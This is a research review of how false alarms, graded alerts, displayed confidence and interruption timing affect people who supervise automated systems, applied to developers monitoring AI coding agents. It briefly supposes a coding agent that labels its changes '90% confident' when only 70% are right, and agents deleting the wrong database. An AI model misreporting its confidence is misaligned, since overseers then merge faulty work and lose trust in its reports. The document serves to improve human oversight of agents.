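The first row fits Meyer's account well. Pilots with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as quickly as pilots with a perfect aid, while pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took about as long to look as pilots with no aid. The second row fits less well. Pilots with the miss-prone aid watched the gauges more, as Meyer's account predicts. But pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid also looked at the gauges about twice as often as pilots with the perfect aid, although their aid had missed only one failure. Under high workload,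 both groups with imperfect aids detected fewer failures than pilots with no aid.

With three false alarms or three misses per group, the pilots had little experience of either error. Dixon and colleagues exposed 32 students to far more errors in an experiment published in 2007. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In the main part of the experiment, the gauge went out of range on 40 of 80 trials. One group's aid caught all 40 failures but added 32 false alarms, while another's caught only 8 failures but gave no false alarms. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

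Misses had the effect that Meyer predicted. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to a true alert in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds), and they found 95% of the failures the aid missed. False alarms slowed the response to true alerts to 1.69 seconds. They also made students worse at the joystick task while the aid was silent, even though its silence always meant nothing was wrong. These students should have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert, but they evidently kept checking it.

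In that experiment each imperfect aid made only one kind of error, which is unusual outside a laboratory. Wiczorek and colleagues gave 60 students aids that made both kinds. The students searched blurred images for the digit 3, and before each image a red cue predicted that the digit was present or a green cue predicted that it was absent. In one comparison the PPV stayed at 90% while the NPV was 75% or 95%, and in the other the NPV stayed at 90% while the PPV was 75% or 95%. Compliance hardly changed with NPV, but reliance on the green cue depended on PPV. Students whose aid had a PPV of 75% showed no sign of using the green cue, although it was right 90% of the time.

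In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) found the same asymmetry in students' decision thresholds and response times, but not in their confidence ratings. A developer might therefore say that false alarms have not changed how much they trust a monitor when it raises no alert, and still start checking unflagged work more often.

Schuler offers evidence for the simpler account. In the dissertation's experiments, participants adjusted their responses to alerts and to silence separately, using PPV for alerts and NPV for silence. A meta-analysis in the same work found that people more often followed alerts without checking as PPV rose, and more often trusted silence as NPV rose. So the two responses largely follow the values Meyer said they should. In several experiments, though, false alarms also reduced reliance on silence, while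 misses had little effect on compliance with alerts.

### Why false alarms can damage both responses

People notice false alarms more easily than misses. A developer who opens an alert and finds a harmless command knows at once that the monitor was wrong, but may learn of a deletion the monitor missed only weeks later, if at all. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms, which are obvious and annoying, lead people to think the monitor is generally unreliable, whether or not it is raising an alert.

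They also suggest two explanations that do not fit the results well. One is that frequent alerts interrupt the other task, but the experimenters measured joystick performance before any alert on each trial, so an interruption would have had to affect later trials. The other is that people look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alert faster, but these students responded more slowly than any other group.

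Differences in how easy errors are to notice cannot fully explain the asymmetry either. It remained when Wiczorek and colleagues made both kinds of error easy to see, by showing students a coloured cue on every aided trial and telling them after each decision whether it was correct. People may fear missing a real problem more than making an unnecessary check, so any doubt about the monitor makes them less willing to rely on it when it gives no alert.

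Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this idea by changing how serious the task seemed. They told some of their 72 students that the task was to screen images for cancer, and others that it was to sort two types of tissue. All the students could look at an image again for a small penalty. Those whose aid was prone to false alarms rechecked images often in the cancer version, whether the aid indicated a target or no target, and much less often in the sorting version after either cue. Even when the two cues were equally reliable, students in both versions rechecked more often after the aid indicated no target, which supports the idea that they feared missing one.

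These experiments suggest that a developer whose monitor raises many false alarms may lose time both opening those alerts and checking work that the monitor did not flag. The extra checking is not necessarily a mistake, but in the example above, developers have more reason to trust the low-threshold monitor when it raises no alert, because it misses one harmful action while the other monitor misses three.

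### When operators stop responding

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or missing response to true alerts after too many false ones. It differs from habituation, which can weaken attention even when every alert is correct. The 12-second delay in the drone experiment and the slower response to true alerts in the joystick experiment are both cry-wolf effects.

Many people match probabilities when alerts are unreliable, responding to about 70% of alerts if about 70% are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described this behavior in 1995. Schuler reports that just under 10% of their participants instead responded to all alerts or none, ignoring a system that was right 25% of the time and obeying one that was right 75% of the time.

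Probability matching wastes information. If 70% of alerts are true and the operator has no way to check them, responding to all of them is correct 70% of the time, while responding to a random 70% is correct 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The loss is larger when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. A developer who used matching with the low-threshold monitor would open about 15% of its alerts and leave most of the true ones unread.

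People are less likely to ignore alerts when they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), whose four experiments Schuler describes, had participants run a simulated chemical plant with alerts whose PPV ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not verify alerts, many ignored nearly all of them if the PPV was 50% or lower. They ignored far fewer when they could look at further information, even if this took more effort. When the workload on their other task increased, they ignored alerts again. The developer can usually check an alert by reading the command, but may stop checking when three agents need attention at once.

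Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies. According to Schuler, they estimated that people did better with a diagnostic aid than without one when it was right more than about 70% of the time, and worse below that. The aid's reliability explained only 41% of the variation in the results.

Designers of agent monitors should not treat 70% as a target. The figure covers all of an aid's judgements, including those where it correctly gives no alert, so almost any monitor reaches it when problems are rare. The low-threshold monitor in the example is right about 95% of the time, although 85% of its alerts are false. A monitor that never issued an alert would be right 99% of the time but miss every problem. PPV and the number of missed problems describe such monitors better.

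More false alarms do not always make people perform worse. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer with a joystick while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the alert made false alarms and misses equally often. In the second, it made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots in the second experiment were sometimes about a second slower to respond, but they were much better at telling which conflicts were real, and they steered more accurately. Each experiment used a different group of 12 pilots, and the experimenters could not fully explain the size of the improvement. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to very rare events, because 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were true.

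Air traffic controllers work with much lower PPVs. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months in a West African upper airspace. These alerts warn that two aircraft are getting too close. Experts judged 313 of them false, a PPV of 0.6%. In most cases the system had mistaken two position readings of one aircraft for two aircraft.

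Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said they analysed such an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they simply suppressed it. No incidents occurred during the period. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipate conflicts and can use other, more accurate alerts. They also cite a 2009 study of air traffic control conflict alerts by Wickens and co-workers, which found little sign of a cry-wolf effect. But the African survey relied on controllers' own accounts of what they did, and two true alerts in 11 months are too few to show whether controllers would respond to one in time. Most of the controllers also said the false alerts increased their workload, which is a drawback even if they never miss a conflict.

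### Alerts that make sense and alerts that do not

Controllers knew what caused some of these false alerts, such as the type triggered by closing an aircraft's record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace. In signal detection theory, an alert they expected in this way is still a false alarm, just like one that nobody can explain.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested whether it matters if unnecessary warnings are understandable or seem random. In a simulator, 64 drivers each drove for about 27 minutes and met 12 minor events, such as a parked car adjusting its position, and five serious events that required braking or steering. One group had no collision warnings, and another had warnings only for the serious events. Two more groups received those warnings plus 12 unnecessary ones, so only 29% of their warnings signalled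 a serious event. For one of these groups, the extra warnings came with the minor events and were understandable. For the other, they came 100 metres before or after the minor events and seemed random.

Drivers braked at 82% of the understandable extra warnings and 35% of the random ones. This difference alone is weak evidence, because the understandable warnings came with a visible event that might make anyone brake. Ratings and later behaviour are more informative. On a five-point scale, drivers rated their trust at 3.8 for the system with understandable extra warnings, 3.3 for the fully accurate system and 2.5 for the system with random warnings. In most of the serious events, drivers who had received understandable extra warnings also braked more often than those who had received random ones, who tended to swerve instead.

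Two monitors with the same positive predictive value (PPV) can have opposite effects on compliance. Lees and Lee suggest this is because drivers could learn what the system reacted to from an unnecessary warning about a car edging out, but could learn nothing from a random one. The benefit may not last, since months of unnecessary warnings could annoy drivers. In the final event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, the type of warning system made no detectable difference.

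For an AI agent, an understandable false alarm might come from a rule that flags every command to delete a database. A developer who sees the alert for a disposable test database can tell why it appeared and expect it next time. An unexplained "high risk" label on an ordinary file edit is more like the random warning. If designers can remove only some false alarms, these results suggest starting with the ones operators cannot explain.

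### Base rates in security operations

None of these experiments used AI agents, and in most of them problems were far more common than an operator of agents would hope to see. The closest real-world parallel is a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's computers for attacks. Software inspects logins, programs and network traffic, almost all of them legitimate, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. Monitoring an agent also involves long logs in which most actions are harmless but a few could do serious damage.

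A detector might inspect a million events a day, 20 of which belong to an attack. If it flags all 20 and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless events, it produces about 1,000 false alarms and has a PPV of 2%. Only a lower false-alarm rate can raise the PPV, because the detector already flags every attack event. For half the alerts to be true, the rate would have to fall to about one in 50,000.

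Many false alarms in such a centre are understandable. An administrator who logs in at night from a hotel looks much like an intruder, but an analyst who knows about the trip can dismiss the alert quickly. A developer can do the same with an alert about a test database that they asked the agent to delete. However, a familiar explanation does not prove that an alert is false, because an attacker can imitate a travelling administrator and an agent can delete the wrong database with the same command.

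Security teams often filter alerts in stages, with software or a junior analyst screening them before a specialist investigates. The developer could do the same. If a second monitor with the same 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate reviewed the low-threshold monitor's 58.5 alerts, it would pass on about 8 true alerts and 2.5 false ones. The PPV would rise from 15% to about 77%, and the pair would still catch about 8 of the 10 harmful actions, one more than the high-threshold monitor. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. If both are language models that tend to flag the same harmless commands, the second will pass on many of the first one's false alarms.

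## Graded alerts and displayed confidence

The developer does not have to choose between the low-threshold monitor and the high-threshold one, because a single monitor can apply both thresholds to the same evidence. It shows a red alarm when the evidence passes the higher threshold, a yellow warning when it passes only the lower one, and nothing when it passes neither. Researchers call this a likelihood alarm, because each level stands for a different probability of a problem. It would sort the 1,000 actions in the earlier example like this:

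| | Red alarm | Yellow warning | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless actions | 9.9 | 39.6 | 940.5 |
| Share that are harmful | 41% | 5% | 0.1% |

These are the same 58.5 alerts that the low-threshold monitor produced, but the developer now sees them divided into red alarms, which are true 41% of the time, and yellow warnings, which are true 5% of the time. If a check takes five minutes, a red alarm is worth opening when a harmful action would take more than about 12 minutes to repair, and a yellow warning when it would take more than about 104 minutes. The developer could open both kinds for a production database and only the red ones for a disposable copy. With a single threshold, the designer has to make that choice in advance for every action.

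### How people use the extra levels

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and a simulated monitor showed how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that automated monitoring can improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood displays can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to attentional load. One worry about such displays was that pilots would respond to fewer alerts if some looked unimportant.

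Later experiments suggest that people do respond to fewer alerts when the alerts are graded, but that most of the alerts they skip are false. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared an ordinary alarm with a three-level one. The ordinary alarm was correct 43% of the time, and participants responded to about 70% of its alerts. The graded system split the same alerts into alarms, which were correct 88% of the time, and warnings, which were correct 29%. Participants responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, which came to 47% of all alerts.

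Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, report those response rates and then add a fourth level. In their experiment, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals by subtracting three-digit numbers, while a monitor checked containers of the finished product. When an alert appeared, they had five seconds to decide, from the alert alone, whether to repair the container. All three systems issued 68 alerts per 100 containers. The table shows how many alerts the students acted on, with the share that were true in brackets.

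| | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, "too high" | 38 of 68 (43%) | 16 of 16 (88%) | 16 of 16 (88%) |
| Amber, "probably too high" | – | – | 12 of 18 (50%) |
| Yellow, "potentially too high" | – | 12 of 52 (29%) | 1 of 34 (18%) |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three alert levels than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the systems, so a developer with graded alerts might waste less time on harmless commands without catching more of the harmful ones. The students did not get more ordering done either, although Wiczorek and Manzey had found that benefit in the earlier experiment.

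The fourth level helped students come closer to the fewest errors they could expect, which was about 17 with either three or four levels. Judging by the response counts, they made about 22 errors with three levels and about 18 with four. Students lost two points for every wrong decision, so the best strategy was to repair whenever an alert was more likely true than false. With three levels, that meant repairing after every red alarm and ignoring every yellow warning. With four, the amber warnings were about as likely to be true as false, so either response to them was about equally good. Students seem to have found the four-level system easier to use well, perhaps because a warning that is true 18% of the time is easier to dismiss than one that is true 29% of the time.

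Wiczorek and colleagues offer an explanation less favorable to the four-level system. Since the students ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, they may have treated yellow as another green, which would have reduced the four levels to two. If so, a two-level alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber, which would be correct about 68% of the time, might have worked equally well, but the experiment did not include one. A designer who adds levels to an agent's alerts should therefore compare them with a single, better-placed threshold as well as with the existing one.

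Graded alerts might also help preserve trust in the monitor. A red alarm is wrong if the developer opens it and finds a harmless command, but the same finding doesn't contradict a yellow warning that reads "possibly harmful". Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people might therefore not count false warnings as errors, which would reduce the cry-wolf effect. This is plausible, but the 44-student experiment recorded decisions, not ratings of trust. A drawback of the vaguer warning is that no single case can show it was unjustified, so a developer would have to keep count to discover that the monitor issues far too many of them.

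### Which probability to show

The students in the plant experiment practised on 100 containers and heard a sound after every wrong decision. The experimenters then told them how often alerts at each level were correct. Operators of AI agents rarely get this help, and a developer who installs a monitor usually has to work out how reliable its alerts are from whatever number the tool displays.

For the low-threshold monitor, that number could be 90% (the hit rate), 95% (the share of all its judgements that are correct) or 15% (the share of its alerts that are true). A vendor could truthfully call either of the first two "accuracy" on a product page. But a developer deciding whether to open an alert needs the 15% figure, and someone who sees "95% accurate" beside an alert will probably think the command is almost certainly harmful.

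The share of alerts that are true can also change, so a tool that displays it has to keep measuring it. If the agents improve and one action in 1,000 is harmful instead of one in 100, only about 2% of the same monitor's alerts will be true.

When an agent labels its own work "90% confident", the figure might refer to the tests passing, the bug being fixed or the agent having understood the request. A developer who mistakes confidence about the tests for confidence about the fix may merge a change that passes every test but leaves the bug in place.

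### Confidence shown all the time

A display can also show confidence continuously, as a number or a moving bar, instead of in levels. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied this with pilots in icing conditions. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) cites the study as showing that continually updated confidence information can improve trust calibration and the joint performance of person and system.

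Okamura and Yamada's own experiment gave a less encouraging result. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and decided at each checkpoint whether to let it check for potholes automatically or to inspect the photograph themselves. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed the automatic inspection's reliability. For the first six checkpoints of the main phase, the weather was good and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm reduced visibility, and the drone's reliability fell to 50%, no better than guessing. People who inspected the photographs themselves during the storm were right about 86% of the time.

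Participants who had only the indicator chose manual inspection 15% of the time in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that was not statistically significant. Okamura and Yamada suggest that these participants saw the indicator change but didn't work out what it meant for their next choice, and that they might have worked it out in a longer session. Participants also had some reason to stay with the drone, because they had a time limit and manual inspection took longer.

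### Cues that respond to the operator's behaviour

The experiment's main purpose was to test a different kind of signal, which Okamura and Yamada call a trust calibration cue. It appears only when a person's choices suggest that they trust the system too much. They define overtrust as a combination of two conditions:

- the person believes that the system is better at the task than they are, and
- the person is in fact better at it than the system.

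A program cannot observe the belief, so it infers the belief from the choice to use the automatic inspection. In the experiment, a cue appeared when a participant chose the automatic inspection in the storm and had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

Just after pressing the "Auto" button, one group saw a red warning triangle, another heard a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz, a third saw a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, and a fourth read "This choice might not be a good idea."

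| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct reports, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

All four groups with cues switched to manual inspection significantly more often when the storm came. But only the group with the written message did so significantly more often than the group with no cue, and only that group became significantly better at telling damaged road from sound road. The differences in the share of correct reports were not significant. Okamura and Yamada think the message worked best because it mentioned the choice, whereas the triangle and the tone only indicated that something was wrong. Still, the message came close to giving an instruction, and participants may have followed it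 without changing their opinion of the drone. The experimenters inferred trust from behaviour rather than asking about it, so the results show a change in reliance but not necessarily in trust.

The results cover 116 of the 194 participants, with 18 to 29 in each group. The other 78 steered the drone off course and ran out of time. If they were also the people most likely to miss a cue, the cues would look more effective than they are.

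An agent tool could apply the idea by tracking how its operator works. If a developer merged several changes to the payment code without opening them, the tool could display a message suggesting that they read the next one. The second condition in the definition would be harder to check. The experimenters controlled the storm, so they knew when people would do better than the drone, but a coding tool would have to estimate both the agent's error rate on that kind of change and the developer's chance of finding the errors. It would also have to allow for good reasons to delegate, such as saving time. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the estimate of the person's ability by a factor below 1 when the person would rather be doing something else, but they have not tested this.

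### Highlighted words and disclaimers in model output

A tool can show how confident a language model is in individual words. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability. The tool can colour low-probability tokens so that readers know which parts to check. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) cite earlier work in which such highlighting reduced overreliance when people used a model to search for information. They wanted to know whether it would also make people less willing to accept correct advice.

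In one experiment, 400 people recruited online each answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. They answered on their own, read advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. One group saw the advice as it was, and a second saw it with a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third group saw the advice with less likely words in pink and the least likely in red, and a fourth read advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people adopted the model's answer to a logic question when their first answer had been different.

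| | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. They also followed correct advice less often, although that drop could have been due to chance. The confidence labels in the vehicle-choice experiment had the same drawback.

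Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between the two, which Bo and colleagues measure as the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. This is curious because the disclaimer was identical on every answer and so contained no clue about which ones were wrong. It may have worked by prompting people to think again. The improvement did not appear in the jar task, and Bo and colleagues doubt that an unchanging disclaimer would stay effective over months of use.

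In the jar task, people who saw highlighting were as likely as anyone else to move towards a good estimate, but less likely to adopt it almost completely (30%, against 47% with plain advice). With the disclaimer, the share who adopted a bad estimate almost completely fell from 32% to 21%. No version significantly improved the balance between relying on good estimates and relying on bad ones.

The value of highlighting depends on how often the model is right. Suppose people kept behaving as they did on the logic questions. If the model were right in half of the disagreements, they would choose correctly 55% of the time with plain advice and 57% with highlighting. If it were right in 90% of them, they would choose correctly 64% of the time with plain advice and 53% with highlighting. Highlighting would do harm in that case because people would reject many more good answers than bad ones. An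 experiment that shows wrong advice half the time therefore tends to make any design that increases suspicion look better than it would with a more accurate model.

Part of the trouble may be what the colours represent. Bo and colleagues marked words red when their log probability was below −1 (a probability of about 37%). A word can have a low probability because the model has no firm basis for a fact, or because it could have phrased the sentence in several ways. An agent that reports "I removed the old table" may have been choosing between "removed", "deleted" and "dropped", all of them true, but a reader who sees "removed" in red could reasonably wonder whether the table is still there. Participants learned what the colours stood for but not how the experimenters had calculated them.

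On the logic questions, the confidence of people who saw highlighted advice rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the model than after right ones. They also spent longer on the advice than people who saw it without highlighting, and rated it less accurate and less helpful.

### Lower trust without less reliance

Another approach is to show which parts of an answer have support. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks a model's answer into separate claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the source papers. Teal cards show claims from the papers that appear in the answer, red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows the proportion of each. The comparison version worked more like a commercial chatbot and linked sentences in the answer to passages in the papers.

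The 26 participants held research roles at NASA. With each version, they edited one draft of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Afterwards they rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft participants kept, with a score of 1 meaning no edits.

| | Links to sources | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
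| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (share of draft kept) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drops in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the differences in reliance and confidence were not. People who trusted the model more also kept more of its draft when they had the source links, but this correlation disappeared with PaperTrail.

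Participants mainly blamed a lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one said it made them depend on the AI more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that learning a crowded interface may have taken effort away from editing, and that people may have trusted the tool as a whole because it showed the model's gaps so openly. Lack of time is the most relevant explanation for an operator with several agents waiting, because a display that raises doubts helps little if the operator has no time to investigate them.

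One participant questioned the system to verify its answers but didn't edit the draft, and so was scored as relying on it completely. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in editing. It is also unclear whether the lower trust was an improvement. A short answer has to leave out some relevant claims, so even a good one produces red cards. The study compared average ratings and did not test whether trust followed the quality of particular answers.

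### When "90% confident" means 70%

All these displays require calibrated probabilities. About 90% of the cases marked 90% should turn out right, and the same should hold at 60% or 30%. Otherwise, the people who pay most attention to the display will make the worst decisions.

Suppose a coding agent marks 100 of its changes "90% confident" and 70 of them are right. Checking a change takes five minutes and always finds any error, while a merged error takes 30 minutes to repair. A developer who believes the label expects to lose 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes by skipping a check, less than the five a check takes, so they merge all 100 changes unread. The actual expected loss is 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes per change, so the developer spends 900 minutes on repairs, when checking everything would have taken 500. Training the developer to attend more closely to the label would not help, because they already responded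 sensibly to it.

The wrong label changes the developer's decision only when an error would take between about 17 and 50 minutes to repair. Below that range, checking isn't worthwhile even at the true error rate, and above it the developer would check even if the label were correct. An overconfident label therefore does the most damage on moderately important work and less on the payment code, provided that the developer knows which changes affect payments.

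Changing the label to "70% confident" would correct the developer's calculations, but the same number on every change would not help them decide which ones to read. In Lee and See's terms, the developer's trust would lack resolution. If the agent could mark 50 changes as 95% likely to be right and 50 as 45% likely, the average would still be 70%, but the developer could check only the 50 less likely to be right. This would take 250 minutes, plus about 75 minutes to repair errors in the other half, for a total of 325 minutes compared with 500 for checking everything.

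Designers can recalibrate a model's probabilities by checking how often its past outputs were correct at each score and fitting a curve that converts scores into those rates. If outputs scored at 90% were correct 70% of the time, the tool would show 70% instead. Designers can only do this once they know which outputs were correct. A security team may eventually learn which alerts were attacks, but a developer might not discover for months that a merged change was wrong, and by then the tool may be using a different model.

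### Security triage and the cost of a mistake

A calibrated probability still does not determine what an operator should do, because that depends on the costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose that security analysts should see a calibrated probability, a label for uncertainty and a recommendation that takes the costs into account. The recommendation is to escalate an alert, or pass it on for investigation, when the probability of an attack is at least

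t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, t is 1/11, or about 9%. This is the previous section's rule for the best threshold, expressed as a probability. An analyst who sees "12% likely to be an attack" might close the alert as probably harmless, even though 12% is above the threshold and the alert is worth checking.

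Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the proposal on a public set of network traffic records, using two detection models. They report large gains:

| | Baseline display | Misleading confidence | Proposed display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated analyst escalates at | 50% | 70% | 9% |
| Attacks missed, logistic regression | 23,693 | 32,490 | 2,286 |
| False alarms, logistic regression | 12,959 | 9,285 | 20,396 |
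| Attacks missed, random forest | 27,400 | 27,509 | 77 |
| False alarms, random forest | 12,034 | 7,681 | 18,007 |

These results come from a simulation in which no analyst saw any of the displays. Each "display" was a rule that escalated every alert scored above a fixed probability. The first two conditions used raw scores, and the third used recalibrated ones. Lowering that probability from 50% to 9% should catch more attacks and raise more false alarms regardless of what is displayed, and a program could apply the same rule without a display.

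Two details give further reason for caution. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that misleading confidence substantially increases missed attacks, but with the random forest model missed attacks rose by 109 from 27,400, and the total cost was slightly lower than with the baseline. They also include a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts, defined as those with a probability between 45% and 55%, even when they fall below the threshold. That range is far above the 9% threshold, so the rule could never change a decision.

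It is not yet known whether people would follow such recommendations. In the chemical plant experiment, students ignored 33 of the 34 warnings that were true 18% of the time, and they were right to, because a missed fault was no worse than an unnecessary repair. The proposed display would recommend escalating alerts that are only half as likely to be true, on the grounds that a miss is ten times worse than an unnecessary escalation. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study in which 40 participants, 25 from a university and 15 from industry, would each triage the same alerts with all three displays.

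## When an alert arrives

The agent that proposes to delete and rebuild the test database could ask the developer when it first finds signs that the database is at fault, ask just before it runs the command, or run the command and report what it did. Asking early gives the developer time to think of something better, but the question is more likely to be unnecessary, since the agent may still find that the fault is in the test. If the agent waits until it is about to run the command, the question is more likely to be needed, but the developer has less time to deal with it.

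Waiting for more evidence before sending an alert can make the monitor's judgements more accurate, which raising the threshold does not do. But the delay makes each true alert less useful.

### Early and late collision warnings

Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, put 120 drivers in a simulator behind a car that suddenly braked. The drivers had to count how often the digit 4 appeared on a display near the mirror, and the button that started the digits also made the car ahead brake. The early warning sounded about 0.15 seconds after the other car began to brake, and the late one after about 1.3 seconds. The same formula set both times, but the early version was based on the driver braking fairly gently and the late version on hard braking, which allows a later warning.

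| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Average speed at impact (zero if no collision) | 0.9 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 4.7 m/s |
| Time until the driver released the accelerator | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
| Time from first braking to maximum braking | 1.91 s | 1.74 s | 1.42 s |

The early warning made drivers release the accelerator sooner, but it did not make them move to the brake faster or brake harder. They could increase their braking more gradually, which may also lower the risk of being hit from behind.

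The late warning halved collisions, even though drivers who received it released the accelerator about as late, on average, as those with no warning. The two groups differed in how often drivers reacted very slowly. In 34 of the 236 events analysed, drivers took about three seconds to react, and 85% of these events ended in a crash. Seven of the 34 involved a late warning and 24 involved no warning. A late warning can still prevent a crash when the driver has not looked up, although it doesn't help a driver who already has.

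Every warning in that experiment was true, so it could not test whether early warnings annoy people with false alarms. *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance*, by Large, Harvey and colleagues, included false alarms. Its 24 participants drove along a simulated high street where pedestrians walked up to the kerb and then either crossed or stopped. The system warned about all of them. When it warned two seconds before a possible collision, four in five pedestrians went on to cross. That share fell to three in five at three seconds, two in five at four seconds and one in five at five seconds.

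Drivers trusted the three- and four-second warnings most, although 40% and 60% of them, respectively, were false. They trusted the two-second warnings significantly less, even though only 20% were false. Trust was also lower at five seconds, but those warnings gave the widest safety margin. Drivers stopped 18 metres from the pedestrian on average, compared with about 6 metres after a two-second warning.

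The researchers changed timing and accuracy together, as tends to happen with real sensors, so the lower trust at five seconds could come from the extra false alarms or from hearing a warning before any danger was apparent. Drivers could also understand the false alarms, since they could see the pedestrian who had set them off. *Investigating the effect of urgency and modality of pedestrian alert warnings* (Large, Kim and colleagues, 2019), a later study by the same group, found no apparent loss of acceptance with earlier warnings, despite many false alarms.

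### Late alarms and trust

Operators can lose trust in a correct alert if it comes late. *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour* (Abe and Richardson, 2004) compared early, middle and late collision alarms in a simulator. Drivers trusted the late ones least, and an alarm that sounded after they had begun to brake reduced their trust. *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) then varied speed and following distance. Trust depended more on how promptly the alarm came than on how much it improved braking, so drivers apparently judged the alarm by whether it came when they expected it. Trust ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a late warning is worth having, and drivers might have given low ratings to the one that halved collisions in the Iowa simulator.

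Early alarms carry a different risk if the system fails. In *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2006), drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to a false one, and they braked late when an alarm failed to sound. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false one, and a missing alarm did not affect them. Early timing thus seems to increase both compliance with alarms and reliance on their absence, which is useful while the system works. A developer whose tool always warns well ahead of trouble may likewise stop looking for problems it has not flagged.

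One compromise is to time the alert by when an attentive person would act. *How to warn of impending crashes without annoying drivers?*, from the University of Michigan, describes researchers who measured drivers' last-moment braking and set the alert to come after most attentive drivers would have braked, but early enough to avoid a crash. Given what Abe and Richardson found, such a system should probably stay silent once the driver is braking. The same would apply to a pop-up about a failed test that the developer has already opened and started to fix.

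### Four ways to time an interruption

A driver about to crash has no choice about when to deal with the warning, but a developer usually does. The computer scientist Daniel McFarlane distinguished four ways to time an interruption:

- Immediate: the interruption appears at once and the person has to deal with it.
- Negotiated: the system announces that something is waiting, and the person chooses when to turn to it.
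- Mediated: a program decides when to pass it on, for example by estimating how busy the person is.
- Scheduled: interruptions arrive at fixed times.

In an experiment published in 2002, McFarlane had people play a simple computer game while a matching task interrupted them in each of these ways. No method was best at everything. When the interruptions were immediate, people did the matching promptly but made more mistakes. When people could negotiate the interruptions, they did well overall but sometimes left the matching task waiting.

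A row marked "needs input" on a dashboard is a negotiated interruption, meaning the developer chooses when to respond. This suits the database request, because the agent has stopped and a delay only leaves it idle. An agent that has begun to delete the wrong database calls for an immediate interruption, even if that causes the developer to make a mistake in other work. The choice depends on how much harm each minute of delay does, which can differ between two alerts that are equally likely to be true.

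People can plan around scheduled interruptions, which is both an advantage and a weakness. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, reported how drivers adapted to the attention reminders in Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and keeps its distance from others automatically. Drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel soon after the first reminder, before it escalated, and went on doing other things between reminders. A quick response was therefore weak evidence that the driver was watching the road.

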